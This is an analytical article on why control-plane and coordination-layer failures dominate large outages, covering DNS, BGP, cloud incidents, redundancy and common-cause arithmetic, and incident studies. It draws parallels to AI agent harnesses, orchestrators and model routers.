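# Control-plane outages and what they imply for AI agent orchestration

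## Control planes, data planes and agent stacks

In a large computing service, the data plane does the work, such as forwarding packets, serving files and answering queries. The control plane decides what the data plane should do and publishes those decisions through routing, naming, scheduling and configuration. Some of the best-known outages of recent years, including Facebook's in October 2021 and OpenAI's in December 2024, began in the control plane while the data plane's machines were in working order.

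AI agents now also depend on coordinating software. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Other programs split tasks among several agents, pick a model for each request and call outside systems. Whether these programs will fail the way control planes do depends partly on what it means to say that control planes cause outages, a claim people use in at least three senses.

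### A page load, and what coordinates it

The terms come from routers, according to *Control planes and data planes* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A router's data plane moves packets by looking up each destination in a table of rules. The control plane writes and distributes those rules.

When someone types a website's name into a browser, the browser first needs the site's numeric address, which machines on the internet use to find each other. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, supplies it. The person's computer sends the name to a server called a resolver, which either has a recent answer or fetches one from the name servers that the site's owner runs or rents. Every answer has a lifetime, after which the resolver has to fetch it again.

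The computer can now send packets to the site, and each router along the way passes them on according to its table. Networks build these tables without a central authority, by exchanging routes with neighbouring networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Operators use BGP to announce their own blocks of addresses and learn about everyone else's, according to *BGP in review for 2025* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. On 8 May 2025, a Thursday chosen because nothing special happened, the table for IPv4, the older address format, began the day with 1,001,332 address blocks, and 83,739 networks took part (The ISP Column, 2025).

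A network can also withdraw an announcement. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) explains that a router receiving the withdrawal searches the announcements it has stored from other neighbours for another path. If it finds one, it starts using that path and announces it; otherwise, it passes the withdrawal on. A mistaken withdrawal can therefore travel around the world through routers that are all working correctly.

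Facebook's outage shows how much the data plane depends on both routing and DNS. On 4 October 2021 the company stopped announcing routes to its own name servers. For a large part of the outage the website's numeric address was still reachable, according to the university course notes *Facebook Outage of 2021*, but nobody could look it up, because Facebook's DNS answers expired after only 300 seconds. The routing fault therefore looked like a DNS failure. Martinho and Strickx recall in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that staff at Cloudflare, which runs a public resolver, at first suspected their own DNS service.

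Cloud computing has the same split. When a customer launches a virtual machine on EC2, Amazon's rental service, the control plane has to find a physical host with spare capacity, allocate network interfaces, prepare storage, generate credentials and apply security rules. The data plane is the running machine. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* points out that the launching machinery can stop altogether without affecting machines that are already running. The data plane's ability to keep working on its last known state while the control plane is down is called static stability. A stored DNS answer is also a last known state, but Facebook's expired after five minutes.

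### Why authors draw the line in different places

Many engineers add a management plane, which consists of the consoles, configuration files and deployment scripts through which people and automation change the system. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis et al., 2015), a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, distinguishes it from the control plane mainly by speed. Control planes send updates within milliseconds, while management planes react over minutes, hours or days. Control state such as a route is also short-lived, whereas management state has to survive a reboot. Location used to distinguish the two as well, because control software ran on each device and management software ran centrally. The document acknowledges that this distinction is less clear in newer networks, where a central controller programs many devices.

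AWS does not separate management from control. Its guide classifies creating, listing and deleting resources as control-plane actions, though several of them look like management by the test of speed and persistence. AWS also counts answering DNS queries as the data plane of Route 53, its DNS service, because that service exists to answer them. For a website that relies on those answers, DNS is part of the coordination, so the same server can belong to either the control plane or the data plane, depending on whose service is being described.

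The broad usage of "control plane", which includes configuration, works better for studying outages because a bad configuration file and a bad route cause damage in much the same way, by reaching every machine that uses them. "Coordination layer" is an even broader term that covers any control plane or its counterpart in an agent system.

### Minutes, reach and causes

Operators measure reliability by unavailability, the fraction of time a system is not working. An unavailability of 0.001 means about 526 minutes of downtime a year, or nearly nine hours. At 0.0001, which the industry calls "four nines" because the system works 99.99% of the time, downtime is about 53 minutes a year, and at 0.00001 it is about five.

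Fifty-three minutes of downtime may be a single outage or about fifty interruptions of a minute each, and it may have affected every customer or only a few. The blast radius of a fault is the set of machines, users or tasks it can affect. Designers try to shrink it by dividing a system into modules whose failures stay inside them, which AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* calls "fault containers".

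Outage reports are hard to compare because they often give a single cause, while an outage usually has a trigger, a defect and a spreading mechanism. The trigger is the event that starts the outage. The defect is the fault that makes the trigger harmful, and it may have had no effect for years beforehand (a latent defect). The spreading mechanism carries the damage beyond the place where it started.

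OpenAI's outage of December 2024 had all of these. The engineering blog ahmet.im quotes and analyses the company's post-mortem. OpenAI ran its services on Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to the machines of a cluster. The rollout of a new monitoring service triggered the outage. Its configuration made every machine run resource-intensive operations on the Kubernetes API servers, which are the cluster's control plane, and each operation used more resources in a larger cluster. A trial in a test cluster, probably a much smaller one, did not reveal the problem. The operations soon overwhelmed the API servers.

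That alone might not have affected running services. But OpenAI's services found each other through DNS, which needed the API servers, and the blog treats this dependency, which existed before the rollout, as the real defect. The deployment pipeline applied the change to all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m., and engineers received their first alerts at 3:13, seven minutes before the rollout finished. Meanwhile, as stored DNS answers expired over about 20 minutes, services that had kept working began to fail.

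This incident would count as a bad deployment if classified by trigger, a design dependency if classified by defect, and partly a naming failure if classified by how it spread. The choice of classification alone can therefore make counts of outage causes differ a lot.

### The parts of an agent stack

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by its function, as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. It describes the implementation as a model plus a harness. NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same two-part definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools.

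The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and determines when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model produces a message for the user. (Bolin, like many others, uses "agent" and "harness" for the same program.) The most similar component in a cluster is the supervisor that runs on each machine and starts and stops programs there.

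An orchestrator is the program or agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, creates subagents to search in parallel and merges what they return. An orchestrator resembles a scheduler, the control-plane part that decides which machine runs which job, but unlike a scheduler it also writes the jobs and edits their results. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, divide orchestrators into fixed workflow code, learned policies and language models. They expect language models to adapt best to unforeseen situations but to make some wrong judgments.

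Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) includes a design in which agents coordinate by reading and writing a common store. It recommends this design for teams that cannot accept a single point of failure, although all the agents still share the store.

A model router decides which model, server or provider handles a request. The router in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit requests. This is similar to route selection in BGP, but a packet router can keep forwarding from its existing table when updates stop. A model router makes a new decision for every request, so if it stops, requests don't reach a model unless someone has built in a default.

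A tool dispatcher turns an agent's request into a call on an outside system, with credentials. It is roughly DNS combined with a login system, since it turns a name into a destination and supplies the permission to use it. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, calls to outside tools go through a proxy that fetches the credentials from a vault and contacts the outside service, so the harness never handles the credentials. Often the dispatcher is part of the harness; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dispatching tool calls among a harness's duties. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, when the product's own code handles the calls and that code is down, the agent may be left waiting for a result.

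Authors disagree about the planes in agent stacks even more than in networking. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* puts each agent in the data plane, and puts request routing, permissions and tool-call management in the control plane above it. Luo and Leon-Garcia also treat an orchestrator as the control plane, but they assign the checking of individual tool calls to the data plane. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) puts the planner that proposes each action in the control plane, though IBM would presumably count that planner as part of the agent. The confusion is understandable, because a model that runs an orchestrator does some of the work and also gives the instructions.

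### Share, frequency and size

The claim that coordination layers are the weak point comes in three forms.

One claim about control planes is that they cause a large and growing share of all downtime. Another is that they fail more often than other parts. AWS makes this claim because data planes have fewer moving parts, which makes failures there "statistically less likely", but its guide gives no failure counts. A third claim is that control-plane failures last longer or reach further. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, bases this claim on how clouds are laid out. Customers spread copies of a service over availability zones, which have separate power, networks and hardware. But the zones share regional control systems, DNS and identity services, so one fault in those can disable every copy at once (a common-cause failure).

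Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Let $f$ be the number of faults a year in some part of a system, $d$ their average length in minutes and $b$ the fraction of users each one reaches. The part then causes the average user $f \cdot d \cdot b$ minutes of downtime a year. Suppose a service has 1,000 machines and no spares, and each machine serves 0.1% of users and fails twice a year for an hour. Machine faults cause the average user 2,000 × 60 × 0.001 = 120 minutes of downtime. If the control plane fails once a year, for three hours and for everyone, it causes 180 minutes. That is 60% of the downtime from one of 2,001 incidents, and the control plane fails half as often as any single machine. Here the size claim is true and the frequency claim is false, but the control plane still has the largest share of downtime. Its share would also rise if the operator bought better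 machines and left the control plane unchanged.

Each claim needs different evidence. Testing the claim about share of downtime requires a complete record of outages, including small ones, with a cause for each. Testing the frequency claim requires fault counts, the number of components and how long they ran, which operators rarely publish. The size claim is the easiest to study because individual post-mortems report how long an outage lasted and how far it reached. But companies mostly write post-mortems about their large outages, so the sample is biased towards big failures, whatever their cause.

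Agent systems can also fail silently, which the arithmetic above counts as zero minutes of downtime. In Anthropic's account of coordination patterns, the failure of a coordinator or router "halts everything". Engineers call this a fail-stop failure, and it is at least visible. But if a router misclassifies or drops an event, the system keeps running but handles nothing. An orchestrator also fails silently when it merges its subagents' findings into a confident wrong answer.

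## How redundancy leaves shared layers as the main source of downtime

Most large services keep several copies of each part, so users lose service only when every copy is down at once. These copies reduce downtime from machine faults but not downtime from a coordinator. As operators add copies, the coordinator therefore accounts for a larger share of total downtime, even if it becomes no less reliable.

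### One coordinator over several copies

Suppose any one of $n$ copies can serve every user, and each copy is down a fraction $c$ of the time. If the copies fail independently, two of them are down together a fraction $c \times c$ of the time, and all $n$ are down together $c^n$ of the time. Requests reach the copies through a coordinator that is down a fraction $s$ of the time. The service works when the coordinator and at least one copy are up, so its total unavailability $U$ is

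$$U = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - c^n) = s + c^n - s\,c^n \approx s + c^n.$$

The term $s\,c^n$ corrects for moments when the coordinator and all the copies are down together, and it is small enough to ignore.

Suppose each copy is down 1% of the time ($c = 0.01$), or about 88 hours a year, and the coordinator is down 0.01% of the time ($s = 0.0001$), or 53 minutes a year. With one copy, the coordinator causes about 1% of the downtime. With two, both copies are down at once 0.01% of the time, the same as the coordinator, so the coordinator causes 50% of the 105 minutes of downtime. With three copies, it causes 99% of 53 minutes. A fourth copy would save about half a minute a year. The same arithmetic applies to an orchestrator that can give a task to any of several interchangeable agents.

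A coordinator can cause most of a system's downtime whether or not it is reliable. If static stability lets the three copies keep working through nine tenths of the coordinator's downtime, total downtime drops from 53 minutes a year to about six, but the coordinator still causes 91% of it.

The coordinator is what AWS's *Availability with dependencies* calls a hard dependency, something the service cannot work without. AWS multiplies the availabilities of these dependencies to get the highest availability a service can achieve. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a downtime budget for Google's services, with the rule of thumb that a critical dependency should have one more nine than the service that relies on it. Five dependencies at 99.999% use up 26 of the 53 minutes a year that a 99.99% service may be down, leaving 27 for the service's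 own faults. By this rule the coordinator in the example is too unreliable for a 99.99% service, because its downtime alone would use all 53 minutes.

Treynor and colleagues also correct the common mistake of counting a shared dependency more than once. If several of a service's dependencies rely on the same naming system, that system counts once, however deep it is in the dependency chain, because each of its failures takes the service down only once.

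Sharing a layer does not by itself add downtime. If a hundred services each ran a private naming system that was down 53 minutes a year, each service would lose 53 minutes, at different times. If they shared one naming system of the same quality, each would still lose 53 minutes, but all at the same time. The average user would be no worse off, but a list of large outages would include only the shared system's.

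### Faults that the copies share

Multiplying failure probabilities is attractive partly because nobody can test for very high reliability directly. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, wants each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail at most once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years for a single unit. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how redundancy gets around this. If two elements each fail with probability 0.0001, multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.00000001 that both fail, a ten-thousandfold improvement on paper with no further testing.

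Redundancy gives this improvement only if the copies fail independently. Downer's clearest counterexample is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was running the same software and shut down milliseconds later. Treynor and colleagues make the same point about data centres. Three independent copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would together give nine nines, but the correlation "is never zero", so the true figure is well above three nines and far below nine. Putting the copies far apart doesn't reliably solve the problem, because copies of one system in distant places may fail together more often than different systems in nearby places.

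Nuclear engineers needed a way to put numbers on this, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) set out one such method. The most widely used model, according to Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, is the beta-factor model. It splits each copy's failure rate into a private part and a part common to all copies. The fraction $\beta$ is the common part divided by the total, so it is also the probability that a failure, once it has hit one copy, has hit them all. Applied to unavailability (which assumes that private and shared faults take equally long to repair), the formula becomes

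$$U \approx s + \beta c + \big((1 - \beta)\,c\big)^n.$$

If 5% of each copy's unavailability is shared, $\beta c$ is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. This shared unavailability is five times the coordinator's own, and extra copies do not reduce it.

| Copies | Downtime a year, independent copies | Coordinator's share | Downtime a year, 5% shared | Coordinator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 1% | 88 hours | 1% |
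| 2 | 105 minutes | 50% | 363 minutes | 14% |
| 3 | 53 minutes | 99% | 316 minutes | 17% |

Even a small $\beta$ can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. The course notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten copies that each fail with probability 0.01. Without shared faults, all ten fail together with probability $10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, that probability rises to $10^{-4}$, the same as for two independent copies.

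With plenty of copies, the coordinator causes most of the downtime only if $s$ is larger than $\beta c$, which in this example means a $\beta$ below 1%. Rausand reports that the checklist in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that act on their signals. As $\beta$ rises from 0.5% to 10%, the coordinator's share of downtime would fall from 67% to 9%. Identical copies of a program probably have a higher $\beta$ than industrial sensors, because an input that crashes one copy will often crash the others, but there is little data for estimating it.

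The model is also limited to shared faults that hit all the copies or none, so it cannot describe a bad release that reaches two copies out of three. Rausand notes that if an engineer removes a shared defect and lowers $\beta$ while leaving the total failure rate unchanged, the private failure rate rises in the model, even though private failures have not become more common.

The share of downtime blamed on the coordinator depends on which failures are counted in $s$ and which in $\beta$. Rausand distinguishes shared causes that an analyst models explicitly from the rest, which the analyst lumps together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure reserves the term "common cause failure" for the lumped group. The coordinator is modeled explicitly, but if the control plane sends a faulty configuration file to all three copies and they crash, an analyst could reasonably count the outage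 against either the copies or the coordinator. If such files account for 0.0004 of the 0.0005 counted under $\beta$, moving them raises the coordinator's share from 17% to 83% without changing a single outage. The arithmetic therefore supports only the fairly weak claim that redundancy concentrates downtime in whatever the copies share, which may be a control plane, a software version, a power supply or a maintenance crew.

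### When the copies need managing

So far we have held $s$ fixed as $n$ grew, which overstates the benefit of redundancy, because something has to notice when a copy fails and move its work to the others. Downer argues that this managing element becomes as critical as the most critical task it protects, and that engineers cannot simply duplicate it, because the duplicates would need a manager too. He quotes a 1993 report to the FAA which concluded that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Cloud control planes often run as several copies that vote, but the copies usually run the same voting software, so one bug can stop them all and $\beta$ is high.

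Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, joined the company's virtual-disk team in 2011, just before an outage that took more than two days to recover from fully. Brooker (2019), in *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, gives four conditions for redundancy to raise availability:

- The complexity it adds must cost less availability than it gains.
- The system must be able to run with a copy missing.
- It must reliably tell healthy copies from unhealthy ones.
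- It must be able to get back to full redundancy afterwards.

In the example, a third copy cuts downtime by 52 minutes a year, so it is worth adding unless it roughly doubles the coordinator's downtime. A fourth copy cuts only another half a minute a year, and a 1% rise in the coordinator's downtime would cancel that gain.

A failing copy can also damage the others. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is 2.8% (2.0% from an explosion and 0.8% from both engines stopping). With four engines, the chance that all of them stop is negligible, but more engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9%. In computing, a failover can spread a fault, as one did at Microsoft 365 in November 2026.

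None of this shows that complexity makes coordinators unreliable on balance. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that reliability requires simplicity. *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025), a post on software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, argues that this holds for single programs but not for large systems, which become more reliable by adding features that make them more complex. Elsewhere, Hochstein compares the Sopwith Camel, a First World War fighter that killed almost as many pilots in training as in combat, with the Boeing 787, which is far more complex and far safer.

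To show that complexity makes control planes less reliable, someone would have to measure complexity without using the outage record, then find that control planes fail more often than equally complex data planes. An operator could also compare its control plane's fault rate before and after adding a layer of redundancy.

### Frequent change and wide reach

A control plane publishes changes, and any change may be a bad one. The number of outages from changes is the number of changes times the share that cause an outage, and a layer that changes more often can have a smaller share of bad changes. For example, a control plane with 1,000 changes a year, one in 1,000 of them bad, has as many bad changes as a data plane with 50 changes a year, one in 50 of them bad.

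Routine changes may be safer. Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* attributes much of the danger to uncommon changes, such as migrations and manual repairs, because the tools for them are less mature and people have less practice. During a migration, each uneventful step also makes people more confident without making the next step safer. The frequency argument needs both numbers for each plane, which deployment logs should contain.

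Treynor and colleagues' budget assumes that a service has one outage a year that affects all users and three that each affect one fifth of them. Together these equal 1.6 full outages, so with 27 minutes left in the budget, each outage can last about 17 minutes. If all four last equally long, the global outage causes 62.5% of the harm.

Dividing the global part into five helps when operators stop a bad change after it hits the first fifth, before it reaches the other four. The sum then drops from 1.6 to 0.8, and the time available to recover from each outage doubles to 34 minutes. Dividing would not help if each fifth failed as often as the whole had, because five outages that each affect a fifth of users add up to one that affects everyone.

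So wide reach is partly a design choice. The evidence needed is a like-for-like comparison, such as how many users a bad configuration change reaches compared with a bad program release at the same operator.

### Safety mechanisms that misfire

Hochstein's best-known argument concerns systems that are already good. According to Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to fix a minor problem or "unexpected behavior of a subsystem whose primary purpose was to improve reliability". The post gives three examples from AWS:

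- In 2012 a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak.
- In 2015 healthy database servers took themselves out of service by following a protocol that was presumably there for fault tolerance.
- In 2017 an engineer was debugging a slow billing system when the company's main storage service went down.

Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* summarises Microsoft's account of a more recent example, an outage of about five hours in Azure's West US region on 23 July 2026. Azure had started a repair on one optical network device. A defect in the tool that calculates a repair's blast radius widened the job to every optical device carrying traffic out of one data centre. A safety check then approved the operation because it tested each device separately and did not test for the loss of all of them at once. The devices withdrew their routes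 together, and the automatic rollback system repeatedly failed to restore them because it needed the connection that had just been lost.

During an August 2026 outage at GitHub, which hosts software code, a bug in how the VS Code editor retries failed requests raised the load on one login service from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

These cases illustrate the conjecture but are weak evidence for it. "Involve" is a loose word, and a reliable system has so many health checks, retries and failovers that almost any large outage will involve one in some way. A proper test would set the rules for classifying incidents in advance and compare major incidents with minor ones. If reliability subsystems appeared in 80% of both, that would show only that they are common.

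The conjecture could also be true for the reason the formula gives. Redundancy removes ordinary failures, so much of the remaining downtime comes from the redundancy mechanisms themselves. This can happen even if a failover system prevents a hundred outages for each one it causes. Showing that such a system does more harm than good would require counting its successful failovers too, and engineers rarely write post-mortems for those.

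### Accidents with several causes

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures will sooner or later interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before anyone can step in. Downer reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers. A control plane that updates thousands of machines within seconds looks like a good candidate for such an accident. But Perrow's argument is about whole systems, so it does not imply that the control plane will fail more often than the other parts. To support that claim, a researcher would have to rate a system's parts for complexity and coupling before looking up their failures.

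Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by a physician interested in patient safety, makes the more testable claim that when new technology removes frequent, minor failures, it often creates rare ones that do more damage. The formula partly supports this, since going from one copy to three cuts downtime from 88 hours, mostly caused by ordinary machine failures, to 53 minutes, caused almost entirely by coordinator failures. But the formula shows only that the large failures remain, whereas Cook expects new ones to appear. An operator could test Cook's claim by recording the frequency and size of its outages before and after adopting, say, automatic failover.

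Cook also disputes the reasoning behind the formula. Surfing Complexity's *On chains and complex systems* (2023) describes the usual picture, in which critical services form a chain and the system goes down when one link breaks. The sum $s + c^n$ represents a chain of two links. Cook denies that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Large systems always contain many flaws, and an accident happens when several that are harmless alone combine. The Azure outage fits this description well. It required both the faulty tool and the blind spot in the safety check, and automatic recovery then failed because the rollback system depended on the lost connection.

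Cook concludes that naming one root cause is always wrong. If so, "the share of downtime caused by the coordinator" has no single true value. A usable substitute is the amount of downtime that would disappear if the coordinator were perfect. For the two-link chain, this gives almost the same answer as before. When an outage has several necessary conditions, each one gets full credit, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, in OpenAI's December 2024 outage, a safe rollout would have prevented the damage, and a naming system that did not need the control plane would have prevented most of it.

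## What incident studies say about where large outages begin

The redundancy formulas show that a coordination layer can cause most of a service's downtime. Records of actual outages should show whether this happens in practice, but they are patchy. Most studies count incidents rather than minutes of downtime, companies choose which incidents to describe, and many descriptions leave out the cause.

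### Google's network failures, plane by plane

The most direct evidence is a ten-year-old study, *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), which analysed all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about network failures over two years and assigned each failure to a plane. Hardware faults and the limits of devices or operating systems went to the data plane. Failures in which control components passed on bad information or interfered with each other went to the control plane. Any failure attributable to a planned operation, such as an upgrade, went to the management plane. The failures split about evenly between the three, except possibly in B4, the network between Google's data centres, where control-plane failures outnumbered the other two kinds combined. If "control plane" is used broadly to include management, roughly two thirds of these failures began there.

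Some of these classifications are debatable. When a broken link triggered a bug in the control software, Govindan and colleagues blamed the control plane, because it should have handled the break. When a link broke during maintenance that should have been safe, they blamed the data plane. They also classify failures of the separate network that carries control messages as data-plane failures, including one that many engineers would call a control-plane failure. In that incident, engineers took down a router on the network to redo its power cabling. The backup router took over so slowly that two copies of a controller lost contact with each other, and both took charge. A watchdog program settled the conflict, but a bug left the new controller with wrong information about the switches, and traffic through the whole site stopped.

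Nearly 70 of the failures happened while a planned operation was in progress on the affected equipment. The operation was not always the cause, and Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week, so some overlap would occur by chance. But the overlap is much too large to be a coincidence unless engineers were working on most of the network most of the time.

A bigger problem is that Google writes a post-mortem only the first time a particular failure happens. If the same kind of circuit board fails forty times, the sample includes that failure once. Hardware faults probably recur more often than software bugs, which engineers can fix after the first outage, so the study may well understate the data plane's share of all failures.

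### Share of outages

The leading cause of outages depends heavily on whose outages researchers count. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a different leading cause for each of several samples from the Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centres.

| Sample | Leading cause |
|---|---|
| Most recent impactful outage at 96 data-centre operators (2025 survey) | Power, 45% |
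| Most common cause of IT service outages, 403 respondents (2026 survey) | Networking and connectivity |
| Outages at outside IT providers, 59 respondents (2026 survey) | Software or configuration errors |
| 122 outages in news and other public reports in 2025 | Damaged fibre and cables outside the data centre |

Donnellan and colleagues also describe ten of the worst outages of 2025. Software or configuration errors caused four of them, at Microsoft Azure, AWS, Cloudflare and the bank Barclays. Ransomware caused three, fires two and a cooling failure one. Software or configuration errors therefore caused all three outages at the big cloud and network providers but only one of the other seven.

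In an older study of online services, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web for reports of outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail and Netflix, in every month from 2009 to 2015. They found 597 unplanned outages and labelled each with one or more of 13 causes. The most common were upgrades (54 outages), network problems (52) and bugs (51). Misconfiguration was a cause of 34 outages and power problems were a cause of 21.

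The reports gave no cause for 355 of the 597 outages, or 59%, so percentages vary a lot with the denominator. Gunawi and colleagues put upgrades at 16%, which is the share of all cause labels that were upgrades. Upgrades contributed to 22% of the outages with a known cause and 9% of all 597. Misconfiguration could have contributed to anywhere from 6% of all the outages, if it played no part in the unexplained ones, to 65%, if it contributed to every one of them. The labels also don't separate control-plane failures from others. "Network" includes both failed switches and DNS mistakes, and one of the failed upgrades was a move to a new power substation.

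*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the outage reports that cloud providers published in 2020. Azure and Google Cloud cited configuration errors most often, followed by overload and network problems. But 46% of the reports gave no cause, and Talluri and colleagues left AWS out because AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

The share claim therefore looks plausible for cloud companies but wrong for data centres in general, where power problems are the leading cause. All of these figures count outages, though, and a cause's share of outages can differ a lot from its share of downtime.

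There is little sign that configuration failures cause a growing share of outages. Power's share of data-centre outages rose from 2020 to 2024, when it reached 54%, then fell to 45% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from only 96 answers and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the drop could be noise. In Uptime's 2026 survey, configuration and change-management failures caused a smaller share of network outages than a year earlier. In Gunawi and colleagues' data, the yearly number of misconfiguration outages showed no steady trend.

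Outages overall have become less common. Half of the operators in Uptime's 2025 survey reported an impactful outage in the previous three years, compared with 74% in 2020. Coordination failures could now cause a larger share of outages if other causes have declined faster, as the redundancy formulas predict, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Failure rates

AWS claims that control planes fail more often than data planes but gives no failure counts. Google's post-mortems leave out repeat failures, so they can't provide the rates needed to test the claim.

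*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018) gives incident rates by type of device, not by plane. Meza used thousands of incident reports from Facebook's data-centre networks between 2011 and 2018, and divided the incidents for each type of device by the number of those devices in service. In 2017, core devices, of which Facebook installs eight per data centre, had one incident per 39,495 hours of service (about 4.5 years), while switches serving a single rack had one per 9,958,828 hours (about 1,140 years). On average, a core device had about 250 times as many incidents as a rack switch.

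This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems that shared parts fail more often. Facebook records an incident only when a fault affects its software, and a fault in a device that carries traffic for thousands of servers is more likely to do that than the same fault in a rack switch. The ratio therefore reflects both how often a device fails and how far its failures reach. Core devices are also mostly data-plane equipment, so their incident rate is weak evidence about controllers.

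In Meza's comparison of two Facebook network designs, by contrast, the one with more coordinating software was more reliable. This newer design used software that routed traffic around faults and repaired common ones automatically. In 2017 the older design had about 2.8 times as many incidents per device. The newer design also used simpler hardware, however, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

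Talluri and colleagues found that the management plane, like computing and networking, was among the types of cloud service that failed most often. That result is closer to AWS's claim, but they counted failures without adjusting for how many services each type contains or how heavily customers use them. The claim about frequency may be true, but public data are not enough to confirm or refute it.

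### Reach and duration

The best evidence that configuration errors reach further than most other faults also comes from Talluri and colleagues. Among outages that affected a single cloud region, overload, failing machines, network errors and maintenance were all common causes alongside configuration errors. Among outages that affected several regions, configuration errors were the most common cause by a wide margin. This still supports the claim, although the pattern is partly inevitable. A broken disk cannot take down two regions, so almost any multi-region outage has to involve something the regions share.

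The evidence on duration supports the claim much less. Gunawi and colleagues had downtime figures for 69% of their outages, and the median ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours depending on the cause. Natural disasters and power failures had the longest medians, while misconfiguration and network problems were in the shorter half. Uptime's list for 2025 shows the same pattern. Ransomware stopped online sales at the retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days and shut down Jaguar's factories for five weeks, whereas the AWS outage in October, which began with wrong DNS records, disrupted many users for several hours. Engineers can reverse a bad configuration faster than they can rebuild after a fire, provided they can still reach the machines.

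Incidents on widely shared devices are not always more severe. At Facebook in 2017, 4% of core-device incidents reached the highest of three severity levels, compared with 5% for rack switches. Facebook had enough core devices in each data centre to lose one without any effect on the network.

In the product $f \cdot d \cdot b$, the case for coordination layers depends mostly on $b$, the fraction of users a fault reaches. Published studies contain some data on $d$, a little on $b$, and almost none on $f$ for control planes.

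### Missing outages and chosen causes

A company's own reports are an incomplete list of its outages. Cetin (2023), in *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, extracted 808 failures of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud from complaints users posted on Down Detector between 2018 and 2020. October 2019 had the second-highest number of complaints about AWS, but Cetin found no outage report for it on AWS's status page. Other sources blamed an attack that flooded AWS with traffic. User complaints are incomplete too: when Talluri and colleagues compared one year of complaints with official reports, users had noticed four of the five major failures GitHub reported, but only two of the four AWS reported.

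Public samples also over-represent popular services, because their outages get more news coverage and their owners tend to explain them in more detail. If control-plane outages are the ones that affect everyone at once, news searches will find them more often than equally costly outages that affect a few customers at a time.

The missing causes are unlikely to be a random sample. Meza notes that the 29% of Facebook incidents with an undetermined cause were typically brief and isolated, so they probably matter little for downtime. Other causes are missing because they are hard to find, and coordination bugs can be among the hardest. Engineers needed several weeks to trace one of Google's network failures to two parts of the control plane holding inconsistent information, whereas a lightning strike takes much less time to identify.

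Counts also depend on which cause researchers label the root cause. Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor instead of a root cause, which is why power can lead its table. But 92% of respondents to its 2026 survey said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, a research talk (Gupta, 2025), calls human error the leading cause of data-centre outages, at 85% by some estimates, and cites Uptime for the figure.

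### AWS's list of its largest outages

AWS publishes a summary after an event with broad and significant customer impact. Its list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025, eleven of them from before 2019. One criterion is "the failure of a significant percentage of control plane API calls", so an outage that only prevents customers from creating new servers may make the list even if their existing servers keep running. This biases the list towards control-plane outages, but some data-plane outages also qualify because the criteria include total power failures, significant network failures, and damage to a large part of any service.

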